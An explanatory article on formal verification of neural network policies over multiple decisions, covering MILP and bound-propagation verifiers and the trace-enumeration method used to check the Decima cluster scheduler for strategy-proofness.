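# Checking a learned policy over several decisions by enumerating the traces of a simulated environment

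## What it means to check a policy over several decisions

A learned policy is a trained function, today usually a neural network, that maps the current state of a system to an action. Engineers train such policies, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), to schedule jobs on computing clusters, steer vehicles and run parts of energy systems. Formally verifying a policy means proving that it never does some forbidden thing for any input in a given set, or finding an input for which it does. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot prove that no such input exists. Most verification tools deal with a single evaluation of the network, with one input and one output. But a policy in use acts repeatedly, and each action changes the state from which it acts next.

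Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, formalized this loop simply. The environment has a set of states and a transition function t, which maps a state s and an action a to the next state t(s, a). The policy f reads s and outputs a = f(s). One turn of the loop leads from s to t(s, f(s)), and the next turn starts there. The transition function is a model that somebody wrote down or trained, and every proof is about that model. In their pendulum experiments, Akintunde and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine in the equations of motion with small neural networks that their solver could handle, so their proofs hold for a pendulum model with approximate sine and cosine functions.

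Another of their examples, a cart of one kilogram on a frictionless track of length 10, shows why guarantees about single decisions are not enough. Each second the policy applies a force a between −1 and 1. A cart at position p with velocity u moves to p + u + a/2, and its velocity becomes u + a. If a move would carry the cart past the end of the track, it stops at the end. If the cart starts at rest at position 0 and the policy always pushes with force 1, the cart passes through 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8, and the fifth push runs it into the end of the track, even though every push was within the permitted range.

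A stricter check on each decision would require the next position to lie on the track. The first four pushes pass this check too. The fifth fails it, but by then it is too late, because from position 8 with velocity 4 even full braking would carry the cart to 11.5. The mistake was the fourth push, since one second earlier, at position 4.5 with velocity 3, the cart could still have braked to a halt at 9. The check could require every decision to leave the cart able to stop, but working out which states allow that already takes a calculation over several steps. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can likewise be robust to noise at every time step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

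### The query about one decision

Checks over several decisions are still built from checks of single decisions. A single-step query consists of the network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. A single-step verifier determines whether f(x) falls in Y for some x in X.

Many policies choose from a short list of actions. The network scores each action, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. The question "Can the policy choose to brake?" becomes a single-step query in which Y contains all outputs where braking scores at least as high as every other action. For example, suppose a toy controller for the cart can push (force 1), coast (force 0) or brake (force −1), and at position p these actions score 5 − p, 0 and p − 6. It pushes below position 5, coasts between 5 and 6, and brakes above 6. If X contains the positions from 4 to 5.8, the controller can push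 or coast but not brake.

Nobody can read the answer directly from a real network this way. The weighted sums inside it are easy to reason about, but the activation function that follows each sum makes the network hard to analyze. This function is commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(x, 0), which replaces negative values with zero.

One way to answer the query is exact search by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which looks for a solution to linear constraints over real and whole-number variables. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed a ReLU with one additional variable δ that works as a switch. For an input x between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, the constraints are:

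- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u · δ
- y ≤ x − l · (1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ x, which together with the first line gives y = x, and the second line then rules out negative x. If δ = 0, the second and third lines give y = 0, and the first rules out positive x. So the constraints hold exactly when y = max(x, 0). A solver takes these lines for every ReLU, adds the weighted sums and the descriptions of X and Y, and either finds values for all the variables, including an input that violates the property, or proves that no such values exist.

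The bounds l and u greatly affect how long the problem takes to solve. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch, and tight bounds show this for many units. In one experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all valid images instead of only the small region around the image being checked. The average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

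Each remaining switch can double the number of cases. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Guy Katz and colleagues had published a proof in 2017, but it had gaps. They treated a violating input as evidence that can be checked quickly, without showing that such an input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of switches as the evidence. Once the pattern is fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, and the problem stays NP-hard even for a shallow network with one hidden layer and a single output.

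Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output that can occur and possibly some that cannot. Suppose two units both compute the same x between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it ignores that the two units are always equal. Better methods carry linear bounds through the network, which preserve more of the relationship between units.

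If the computed set does not touch Y, the property holds. If it lies wholly inside Y, every input violates the property. If it lies only partly inside, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from outputs that the network never produces. The tool then usually applies branch and bound, which splits the input region, or fixes some ReLUs to one side of zero, and repeats the calculation on each smaller case.

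Results from the field's annual competition give an idea of how much the splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, using bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting. The two tools found similar numbers of counterexamples (1,182 and 1,007), but α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and SuperSimple proved 544.

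### Sound and complete

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if the property is true whenever it returns "holds". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require that a complete verifier never return "unknown" and that every "violated" be correct. Exact MILP search is sound and complete, while bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a time limit blurs this distinction, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves queries open. With more time, though, the complete verifier will settle more of them.

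Both words describe algorithms, and software can implement its algorithm incorrectly. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The proofs also usually assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs on finite-precision numbers and so introduces rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues accept that the verdict on a borderline counterexample can depend on such numerical details.

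### From single decisions to traces

A trace is a finite sequence of decisions and, where they matter, the states those decisions produce. The horizon T is the number of decisions over which a property has to hold. For the cart, a property might forbid every trace in which the controller brakes immediately after a push.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) defines a violation of a safety property as a finite run that ends in a bad state, so any particular violation will show up if T is large enough. But a proof for T decisions does not show that the policy is safe at decision T + 1, and if time is unbounded, whether the policy is safe can become undecidable.

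If the policy has finitely many actions, a program can list the possible traces with the help of a single-step verifier. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, did this for a scheduler of computing jobs. In outline the procedure is:

1. Start with an empty trace and the set of initial states.
2. Pick an unfinished trace. For each available action, run a query: is there an initial state from which the policy follows this trace and then takes this action?
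3. Extend the trace by every action for which the answer is "yes" or "unknown".
4. Update the state with the transition function.
5. Discard each trace that can no longer violate the property. If a trace matches a forbidden one, stop and report it.
6. Repeat until no unfinished trace is left. If nothing matched, the property holds in the model up to the horizon.

The procedure always ends, because K actions over T decisions allow at most K^T traces of full length. But five actions over ten decisions allow almost ten million traces, so whether the procedure is practical depends largely on step 5 and on how many actions the policy can actually take in each state.

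In the toy example, the cart starts at rest somewhere between 4 and 5.8, and the program checks the rule that the controller must not brake directly after a push. The first queries show that the controller can push or coast. A trace that begins with coasting cannot become "push, brake" within two decisions, so the program discards it. A trace that begins with a push requires a starting position of at most 5. The push adds 0.5, which puts the cart at 5.5 or less. Braking requires a position of at least 6, so the controller cannot brake next and the rule holds.

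This argument relied on the fact that, at the first decision, the controller pushes only from 5 or below. An encoding is the set of constraints that represent the network, the actions and the environment for a solver. A complete multi-step encoding keeps every constraint that earlier decisions impose, while an incomplete one drops some of them, which makes each query smaller. Suppose an incomplete encoding drops the condition for the first push and keeps only the movement. The cart can then be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.3 after one step, and an exact solver will correctly report that braking is possible under these constraints, for example from a start at 5.7. But the controller coasts at 5.7. "Push, brake" is a spurious trace, which is a trace that the encoding admits but the real policy and environment model cannot produce.

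A reported violation is guaranteed to be real only if both the verifier and the encoding are complete. An exact solver cannot make up for a constraint missing from the encoding, and bound propagation may fail to rule out a trace even when the encoding has every constraint. For a matching trace, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues therefore returns "violated" if both parts are complete and "unknown" otherwise. Proofs remain valid without completeness because dropping constraints or over-approximating outputs can only add traces. If no trace in the enlarged collection is forbidden, no real one is either. After an "unknown", if the solver supplies a concrete initial state and the transition function is deterministic, one can simulate the policy from that state to see whether the forbidden trace occurs. If it does not, another initial state might still produce it.

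Keeping all the constraints takes a lot of computation. The straightforward method, unrolling, places one copy of the network in the encoding for each time step, and Mandal and colleagues give this as the reason neural network verifiers struggle with properties over time. Akintunde and colleagues show that reachability after a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, as it is for one step. But their pendulum encoding contained 246 binary variables per step, and the solver's running time rose from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight.

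### How far the tools have come

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call step-wise methods the most mature class of tools for verifying reinforcement learning policies. An engineer can often apply a verifier built for image classifiers directly to a policy, because a single-step query needs no model of the environment. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods cover several steps: one uses Lyapunov functions from control theory, one monitors the policy while it runs, and one estimates the probability of meeting a temporal specification.

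Verification over several steps also has no standard benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements in a common form. The format for stating problems was another obstacle. An unrolled policy applies the same network several times, and version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, could not express properties of that kind. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove that limit. For now, most studies of multi-step verification use their own policy, environment model and horizon, so their running times are hard to compare.

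## The cluster scheduler: enumerating its possible decision sequences

Wu and colleagues applied trace enumeration to Decima, a neural network that decides which piece of work a computing cluster should start next. Their tool, vegas, checks whether a user can get a job started earlier by exaggerating its size. Decima chooses from a list that changes after every decision, whereas the cart controller always has the same three actions.

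### How Decima picks the next stage

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) introduces Decima, a scheduler for Spark, which processes large data sets on many machines. A Spark job consists of stages, and each stage consists of tasks that run the same code on different pieces of the data. A stage can start only after its parents, the stages that supply its input, have finished. These dependencies form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows lead from each stage to its children, the stages that use its output, and never form a cycle. The state of the cluster is a collection of these graphs, one per job, with some numbers attached to each stage. At any moment, the scheduler can choose among the stages whose parents have all finished, which Wu and colleagues call frontier nodes.

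Decima takes five numbers as input for each stage of a job. Two are the number of tasks left in the stage and their total duration. The other three describe executors, the processes that carry out tasks: how many the job holds, how many are waiting for an assignment, and whether the waiting ones come from this job.

Decima is a graph neural network, so it passes information along the arrows of the graph. For each stage v it computes a vector e_v, called an embedding, from the stage's own numbers x_v and the embeddings of its children:

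e_v = g( Σ f(e_u) ) + x_v, where the sum runs over the children u of v

The calculation starts with the stages that have no children and works backwards. Decima uses the same two small neural networks, f and g, at every stage. Mao and colleagues found that Decima needs the outer function g to learn good policies. A good scheduler has to compute the critical path, the longest chain of work that must run in sequence. This requires taking a maximum over each stage's children, which a plain sum of f(e_u) cannot express.

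Other networks of the same form combine the embeddings of each job into a summary y, and the summaries of all jobs into a vector z for the whole cluster. A final network computes a score for each frontier node from e_v, y and z. Because every score depends on z, a change in one job can alter the ranking of stages in all the others.

Mao and colleagues trained these networks by reinforcement learning on simulated workloads, with a penalty that grows with the number of unfinished jobs. On a Spark cluster of 25 machines, Decima reduced the average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

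The version of Decima that Wu and colleagues verify always picks the stage with the highest score. In the original's released code, *actor_agent.py*, a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and Decima draws the next stage at random according to them. Softmax gives every frontier node a probability above zero, so without this change no proof could show that the scheduler never picks a particular node. The original Decima also sets a limit on the number of executors for the chosen job, whereas a trace in vegas records only the stages.

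### Strategy-proofness

A scheduler is strategy-proof if users gain nothing by misstating what they need. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of utilization, such as 80%. Some users ran loops that did no useful work to raise their utilization. Decima can take its task durations from measurements of earlier runs, so a user could inflate them in the same way.

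Wu and colleagues note that simple rules such as first in, first out are strategy-proof. Nothing in Decima's design guarantees this, so they set out to check it. Their definition starts from one concrete job profile, meaning a set of job graphs G with all their numbers. It singles out one job G_a, whose owner may lie, and assumes that with honest numbers the scheduler picks no stage of G_a during the first T decisions. Let C_a be the frontier nodes of G_a. For each stage i in C_a, let n_i be the true number of tasks and d_i their true total duration. The owner may report any n_i′ and d_i′ that satisfy three conditions:

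- n_i ≤ n_i′ ≤ α · n_i
- d_i ≤ d_i′ ≤ α · d_i
- d_i′ / n_i′ ≥ d_i / n_i

The constant α > 1 limits the exaggeration. The definition allows separate limits for tasks and duration, but the experiments use the same value for both. The third condition requires the reported average task to be at least as long as the true one. All other numbers in the profile stay the same.

Suppose a stage has 10 tasks with a total duration of 100 seconds, and α is 10, the value used in the multi-step experiments. The owner may claim 50 tasks and 500 seconds. Claiming only 300 seconds for those 50 tasks would break the third condition, because the average would fall from 10 seconds to 6. The permitted reports fill a triangle on a plot of duration against tasks. The solver treats both quantities as real numbers, so the triangle also includes fractional task counts such as 37.4. This does not weaken a proof, but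 a counterexample could depend on a report that no user could submit.

The scheduler is T-step strategy-proof for G and G_a if no permitted report gets the job scheduled within T decisions. With φ(X′) for the three conditions on the reported features X′, and τ for a trace, the property is:

φ(X′) → unreach({ τ : |τ| ≤ T and τ contains a stage from C_a })

The set in braces contains the forbidden traces, and "unreach" means that none of them can occur. The definition only needs to cover the stages in C_a because no other stage of the job can become available until the scheduler has picked one from C_a. The property also covers jobs that would wait only briefly. For example, if an honest report would get the job its first turn at the fourth decision, setting T = 3 tests whether a false report can make that turn come earlier.

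Strategy-proofness allows the scheduler's choices to change in response to the lie, as long as the liar's job does not benefit. The robustness properties common in work on image classifiers instead require the output to stay the same.

The definition covers only overstating the work. Decima tends to finish short jobs quickly, so understating it would be the more obvious lie, but Wu and colleagues do not test this.

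The property is also local, since a proof for one profile does not cover other graphs, or the same graphs with other true durations. According to the documentation of the released tool, *vegas*, each query has to refer to a particular job profile. A global version would let the true features vary as well. The solver would then need a second copy of the network to work out which job would have won with the true features, which would double the size of the problem. The third condition would also no longer be linear. With d_i and n_i fixed, it can be written as d_i′ · n_i ≥ n_i′ · d_i, which multiplies variables only by constants. If d_i and n_i vary too, the condition multiplies variables by each other, and the solver would need an approximation.

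### The model of the cluster

After each decision, a transition function t maps the current graph G and the chosen stage v to the next graph t(G, v). In the general model, it can add or remove nodes and apply an affine map x′ = Ax + b to the features of the remaining nodes. In Decima's code, for example, one feature is a job's executor count divided by 20, so giving the job one more executor adds 0.05. Affine maps suit an MILP solver because they can be written as linear constraints without binary variables.

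Wu and colleagues state that such updates match the real cluster exactly for a wide range of initial states. For simplicity, they exclude new jobs, so nodes only disappear in their experiments. Decima, however, ordinarily handles new arrivals. Mao and colleagues trained it on continuous streams of jobs because policies trained on fixed batches did badly when jobs kept arriving. A proof over five decisions therefore applies only if no new jobs arrive during them. A single new job would change the cluster summary z, which could change every score.

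The model is deterministic. The scores determine the chosen stage (apart from exact ties), and the stage determines the next graph, so each report leads to exactly one trace. The search follows several traces only because it considers all permitted reports at once. If some reports make the scheduler start with stage v1 and others with v4, the search branches, and each branch represents part of the triangle of reports rather than chance or uncertainty about how the cluster behaves.

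### The algorithm line by line

Written out in slightly simplified form, with B for the set of forbidden traces, the enumeration procedure outlined earlier becomes:

```
 1  stack ← [empty trace]
 2  while the stack is not empty:
 3      τ ← take the top trace off the stack
 4      r ← match(τ, B)
 5      if r is MATCH:     return VIOLATED or UNKNOWN
 6      if r is NOMATCH:   go back to line 2
 7      M ← conditions on the initial features
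 8      G ← initial graph
 9      for each stage v in τ:
10          add to M: the network applied to G
11          add to M: "v has the highest score"
12          add to M: the feature changes caused by v
13          G ← t(G, v)
14      add to M: the network applied to G
15      Q ← possible_actions(M, frontier nodes of G)
16      for each v in Q: put (τ followed by v) on the stack
17  return HOLD
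```

The stack holds partial traces that the algorithm has yet to process. Because the algorithm always takes the newest one, it follows one sequence of decisions to its end before returning to the alternatives.

Line 4 compares the partial trace τ with the forbidden traces. If τ equals a forbidden trace, the result is MATCH and the search ends. The answer is then VIOLATED, or UNKNOWN if the encoding or the verifier is incomplete. If no forbidden trace begins with τ, the result is NOMATCH, and the algorithm discards τ and all its extensions. Otherwise, τ is only the beginning of a forbidden trace, and the algorithm must extend it.

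Lines 7 to 14 collect the constraints for this extension, which describe an initial report, the decisions made so far and the current graph. To run faster, vegas can leave out the constraints that lines 10 and 11 add about earlier decisions. Line 15 then uses the single-step verifier to find which frontier nodes could come next. For each candidate v, the verifier tries to prove that some other stage always scores at least as high. If the proof fails, v counts as possible, and line 16 puts the longer trace on the stack. If the stack runs empty without a match, the algorithm returns HOLD.

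A function that performs the comparison in line 4 can replace an explicit list of the set B. For strategy-proofness, the function returns MATCH if the last stage of τ belongs to C_a, and NOMATCH if τ has T stages and none belongs to C_a. Otherwise the trace needs extending.

Dropping traces by their prefix helps some properties much more than others. For strategy-proofness, the algorithm can drop nothing before the horizon, because any trace with fewer than T decisions could still continue with a stage of the liar's job. With T = 5, as in the experiments, it has to follow every sequence of five decisions. It can stop much sooner when the property is about the order of two stages.

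### A small example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two jobs and the property "v5 cannot be scheduled before v3". In the first job, stage v1 has to finish before v2 and v3 can start. In the second job, v5 has to wait for v4. A trace is forbidden if it ends in v5 and does not contain v3.

The frontier nodes are initially v1 and v4. The algorithm checks whether the scheduler always picks the same one first, finds that it can pick either, and puts both one-stage traces on the stack. Suppose the algorithm continues with v4. Some forbidden traces begin with v4, so the trace must be extended, and the frontier nodes are now v1 and v5. If the scheduler could pick v5 next, the trace v4, v5 would match a forbidden trace and the search would end. Suppose the verifier rules this out. The only extension is then v4, v1, after which v2, v3 and v5 are available.

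Suppose the verifier rules out v5 again, but not v2 or v3. The algorithm drops the trace v4, v1, v3 because v3 has come before v5, so nothing later can violate the property. The trace v4, v1, v2 is still open, with v3 and v5 left to choose from. If v5 can win next, the trace v4, v1, v2, v5 matches a forbidden one and the search ends. If not, only v3 can follow, so the branch is finished and the algorithm moves on to the traces that begin with v1.

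The dependencies between the five stages allow 20 complete orders, but the algorithm does not need to build any of them in full. v5 is available before v3 has run in six situations: after v4; after v4, v1; after v4, v1, v2; after v1, v4; after v1, v4, v2; and after v1, v2, v4. To prove the property, the verifier has to rule out v5 as the next choice in each of these situations that the scheduler can reach.

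### Why the search ends and why HOLD is reliable

The bound of K^T traces still applies when the list of actions changes, with K as the largest number of possible actions at any step. Wu and colleagues replace T with R, the length of the longest forbidden trace, because the algorithm never extends a trace beyond that length. In the example, K = 3 and R = 4, which gives 3^4 = 81 full-length traces, or 121 with the 40 shorter ones included. Because of the dependencies and the early stopping, the algorithm checks at most 16 traces, including the empty one, if the property holds.

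For strategy-proofness, R equals the horizon T. The bound limits the number of traces but not the running time, because the verifier must solve queries about a large network for every extension.

The soundness proof assumes that the constraints in M exclude no real behaviour, and that Q contains every action that the scheduler can really take. Q may also contain actions that it cannot take. Now suppose the algorithm returned HOLD although some permitted report leads to a forbidden trace b. The proof follows b through the search by induction on its length:

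1. The empty trace, with which b begins, is on the stack at the start.
2. Suppose the first j decisions of b have reached the stack, and b is longer than j. When the algorithm takes this partial trace off the stack, it cannot drop it, because a forbidden trace begins with it.
3. The algorithm computes Q. The report really does lead to the next stage of b, so Q contains that stage, and the first j + 1 decisions of b go onto the stack.
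4. By repetition the whole of b reaches the stack and line 4 returns MATCH. The algorithm therefore cannot have returned HOLD, which contradicts the assumption. (If it had stopped earlier at some other match, it would not have returned HOLD either.)

The proof works with any single-step verifier that never rules out a possible action. It depends on almost nothing specific to schedulers or neural networks.

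### The single-step engine

Most of the encoding comes from the constraint "the network applied to G". Decima has only 12,736 parameters, but it applies the same small networks at every stage of every job, and a verifier has to write out each use separately. The result has 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately. In the single-step experiments, the median number of activation units is 5,845 for profiles with five jobs and 10,997 for profiles with ten. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of returning zero. Like ordinary ReLUs, they consist of two linear pieces, so an MILP solver can represent them exactly.

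Bound propagation alone does badly on such a deep network because the bounds tend to loosen with each layer. When Wu and colleagues allowed reports up to eight times the true values, a forward pass without further search settled none of their 298 single-step queries.

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds by using the property being checked. The forward pass is ordinary bound propagation, which ignores the property. The backward pass assumes that the property is false, for example that a stage of the liar's job gets the highest score, and computes what each unit would have to output for that to happen. It goes from the last layer towards the first and solves two linear programs per unit, one for the smallest possible value and one for the largest. If the two passes leave some unit with no possible value, the property holds. In their toy network, the permitted inputs keep one unit between −0.1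 and 1, while a violation would require it to be at most −1.5.

If there is no such contradiction, the engine uses the narrower bounds in another forward pass and continues alternating the two passes. It stops when a round fixes no more units to one of their two linear pieces, usually within six rounds. On the same 298 queries, this repeated refinement proved 119 properties without search.

If a query remains unresolved, the engine sends an exact MILP encoding of it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The refinement helps here too, because it leaves fewer switches. With this fallback, the engine is sound and complete.

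The engine also saves work by grouping candidate stages. Suppose it has to prove that v1 always scores higher than v4, v5 and v6. Decima computes every score with the same final network, so the three stages differ only in their embeddings. If the embeddings are one-dimensional and lie between −2 and 2, −1 and 3, and 3 and 5 respectively, the engine replaces the three stages with a single imaginary stage whose embedding can be anything from −2 to 5. If v1 always scores higher than the imaginary stage, it always scores higher than all three, so one query is enough. If the proof fails, the engine takes out the stage whose removal shrinks the range most, here v6, checks it separately, and tries again with a range from −2 to 3.

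During trace enumeration, vegas groups the frontier nodes by job, because stages of the same job often get the same verdict. It also continues past the first stage it cannot rule out, because line 15 needs the full list of possible actions. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of grouping on 66 single-step queries with ten jobs, in which the liar's job had at least four frontier nodes. The engine solved all 66 with and without grouping, but grouping cut the total time from 33,061 to 16,028 seconds. In two of the cases with five or ten jobs, grouping gave no speedup or even slowed the engine down, because attempts to treat several stages together kept failing and the engine checked most of them one by one.

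## Three ways to encode the earlier steps

To find out which actions can follow a partial trace, vegas needs constraints that describe how the cluster reached its current state. Wu and colleagues list three parts that an exact encoding contains for every past step t:

- **Network:** the scores at step t are the ones Decima computes from the graph and features at step t.
- **Action:** the stage chosen at step t has the highest score among the frontier nodes.
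- **Update:** the graph and features at step t + 1 follow from those at step t and the chosen stage.

The naive complete encoding keeps all three parts by unrolling. A query about the fifth decision contains five copies of the network, including the one for the current state. At the median size for five-job profiles, the five copies have about 29,000 activation units in total, or somewhat fewer because stages disappear along the way.

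The incomplete encoding keeps the updates but encodes the network only at the current step. The updates are affine maps, so the current features remain an affine function of the initial report. The query therefore stays as small as a query about one decision, however long the trace is.

Keeping only one of the two missing parts would not exclude any report. A copy of the network alone produces scores for every input, and with the action constraint alone, the solver can choose the scores freely.

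### A worked example

This example is constructed for illustration. A number x lies between 0 and 1, and the state at step t is x_t = x − 0.2(t − 1), so it falls by 0.2 per step whatever the policy does. Action A scores x_t and action B scores 1 − x_t. The policy takes the action with the higher score, and either one in a tie. A is therefore possible whenever x_t is at least 0.5, which means that x must be at least 0.5 at step 1, 0.7 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 3. The exact traces of length 3 are:

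| Starting number x | Trace |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | BBB |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | ABB |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | AAB |
| 0.9 to 1 | AAA |

With the incomplete encoding, the solver's only constraints at step 3 are that x lies between 0 and 1 and that x_3 = x − 0.4. A is possible from x = 0.95, for instance, and B from x = 0.2. Both actions are also possible at steps 1 and 2, so the program extends every partial trace in both ways and produces all eight combinations. Four of them (ABA, BAA, BAB and BBA) are spurious.

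The property "A never follows B" forbids the trace BA. The complete encoding of this trace requires x ≤ 0.5 for the B and x ≥ 0.7 for the A. No number satisfies both, and the same kind of contradiction rules out an A after a B at step 3, so the property holds. The incomplete encoding contains only x ≥ 0.7, so the search reaches a forbidden trace and has to return UNKNOWN.

Each decision in BA is possible by itself. The policy starts with B from 0.3, and it takes A at step 2 from 0.8. But no single starting number leads to both decisions, and the incomplete encoding doesn't require them to come from the same one.

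Missing constraints can only add traces, so a counterexample may be spurious but a proof remains valid. The incomplete encoding can still prove some properties over several steps. For example, it can prove that the policy never takes A at step 4, because the updates give x_4 = x − 0.6, which is at most 0.4 whatever the policy did earlier.

### How spurious traces multiply

If the state fell by only 0.05 per step, both actions would be possible at each of the first ten steps. The real policy can switch from A to B but never back, so it would have 11 traces of length 10. The incomplete encoding would allow 2^10 = 1,024 traces, of which 1,013 would be spurious.

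The number grows so quickly because the program extends a spurious trace just like a real one. In the scheduler, if the incomplete encoding wrongly allows v4 as the next stage, the transition function updates the graph as if v4 had run, v5 becomes available, and the next query is about a sequence of decisions that no permitted report can produce. Every extension of this trace is also spurious, so a false choice at the first decision usually causes far more extra work than one at the last.

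### Replaying a candidate counterexample

For BA, the solver might return x = 0.8. Running the policy from there gives A, A and B, so this input is not a counterexample.

If the model is deterministic, a successful replay proves that the property is violated, even if the solver found the input with an incomplete encoding. A failed replay rules out only that one input. Suppose the property is "B never follows A". For the trace AB, the incomplete encoding requires only x ≤ 0.7. If the solver returns 0.3, the policy takes B twice and the replay fails. But from 0.6 the policy takes A and then B, so the property is false.

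Verifiers use the same test within single-step queries. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a search in which the bounds for a subproblem can produce a candidate input. If the input violates the property, it is a counterexample. If not, the subproblem stays open, and the tool ranks it by how likely it is to contain a counterexample.

A failed replay also shows where the policy departs from the trace. From x = 0.8, the policy takes A at step 1 instead of B. Restoring the network and action constraints for step 1 adds x ≤ 0.5 to the encoding, which removes the spurious trace BA. In program verification, this approach is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It starts with a coarse model, looks for a path to an error, and refines the model if the path is spurious. One round may not be enough because, as *Craig Interpolation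 in Program Verification* (2026) points out, error paths of other lengths can remain.

Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this loop for neural policies. Their method describes states by a set of predicates, conditions that a state either meets or does not, and over-approximates how the policy can move between the resulting groups of states. When it finds a spurious unsafe path, it uses the sources of the error to choose new predicates. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend the approach from nondeterministic to probabilistic systems in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each configuration of vegas uses one type of encoding throughout.

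Replay is sometimes unavailable or inconclusive. Bound propagation may fail to rule out an action yet give no input to run. If the environment can respond to an action in several ways, one run follows only one of them, and the forbidden trace may lie on another. Even a successful replay confirms the trace only in the model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a neural network drives a simulated car, and the simulator approximates continuous motion by a series of short steps. One crash that occurs at 10 steps per second disappears at 100.

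### The proof-transfer encoding

Much of an unrolled encoding is repetition. Decima computes its stage embeddings by passing messages along the arrows of the job graphs, and no arrows connect different jobs. So if a decision changes only one job graph, the stage embeddings in all the other jobs stay the same.

Wu and colleagues therefore build one combined network for the whole trace and add only the parts that change at each step. They call this the proof-transfer encoding, although it reuses variables and constraints rather than finished proofs.

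In the earlier two-job example, v1, v2 and v3 belong to one job and v4 and v5 to the other. Suppose the scheduler picks v4 first. The naive encoding needs five stage embeddings for the first step and four for the second, nine in total. The proof-transfer encoding needs the original five and a new one for v5, six in total. If the scheduler then picks v1, the naive encoding adds three embeddings, while the proof-transfer encoding adds two, for v2 and v3.

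v5 needs a new embedding even though it does not receive messages from v4. One of its input features is the number of executors that its job holds, and this number can change when the scheduler assigns an executor to v4.

With J jobs of similar size and T decisions that each change one job, the naive encoding contains message passing for J · T job graphs, while the proof-transfer encoding contains it for J + T − 1. For five jobs and five decisions, that is 25 graphs for the naive encoding and 9 for proof transfer.

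The scores cannot be shared in this way, because they all depend on the cluster summary z, which changes whenever any job changes. Each step therefore needs a new z and, for every frontier node, a new copy of the score network. In the version of Decima that Wu and colleagues trained, this network has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, so each frontier node adds 56 hidden units per step.

Parts of the summaries can still be reused, because the summary y of an unchanged job stays the same. In the design of Mao and colleagues, z has the form g(Σ f(y)), where the sum runs over the jobs and f and g are small networks used only at this level. Since f(y) also stays the same for an unchanged job, an encoding has to recalculate f only for the changed job, and then the sum and g.

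The proof-transfer encoding is exact because it drops no constraint. A new copy of an unchanged job would apply the same functions to the same inputs, so its variables must equal the old ones. Deleting these duplicates turns a solution of the naive encoding into a solution of the proof-transfer encoding, and copying the shared values back reverses this. The two encodings therefore allow the same reports and traces.

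Sharing variables can also make the search easier. During its search, an MILP solver temporarily lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. Two copies of the same unit can then have different outputs, although they are always equal in the real network. Using one shared variable for both copies prevents this.

The method suits strategy-proofness particularly well. Only the liar's numbers vary, so the embeddings of the other jobs are constant along a given trace. The graph of the liar's job does not change until a trace contains one of that job's stages, at which point the search stops. If the job's other features do not change either, all the decisions can share one copy of its embeddings and its job summary.

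There would be no saving if every decision changed every job. One of Decima's features could cause this, because Mao and colleagues include the number of executors available across the cluster in every stage's features. Whenever that number changed, the encoder would have to recompute every embedding. However, Wu and colleagues observe that only a small subset of the job graphs changes between Decima's decisions.

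Reuse would also save no message passing for a cluster with a single job, since J + T − 1 equals J · T when J is 1. In the cart controller, position and velocity feed into the same network and usually both change with every move, so there is no separate part to reuse.

### Reusing work from one query in the next

The proof-transfer encoding avoids duplication within a query, but the enumeration algorithm still builds a new set of constraints for every partial trace, even though neighbouring traces share most of their decisions. Research from 2025 and 2026 on other verification tasks offers several ways to reuse work across queries.

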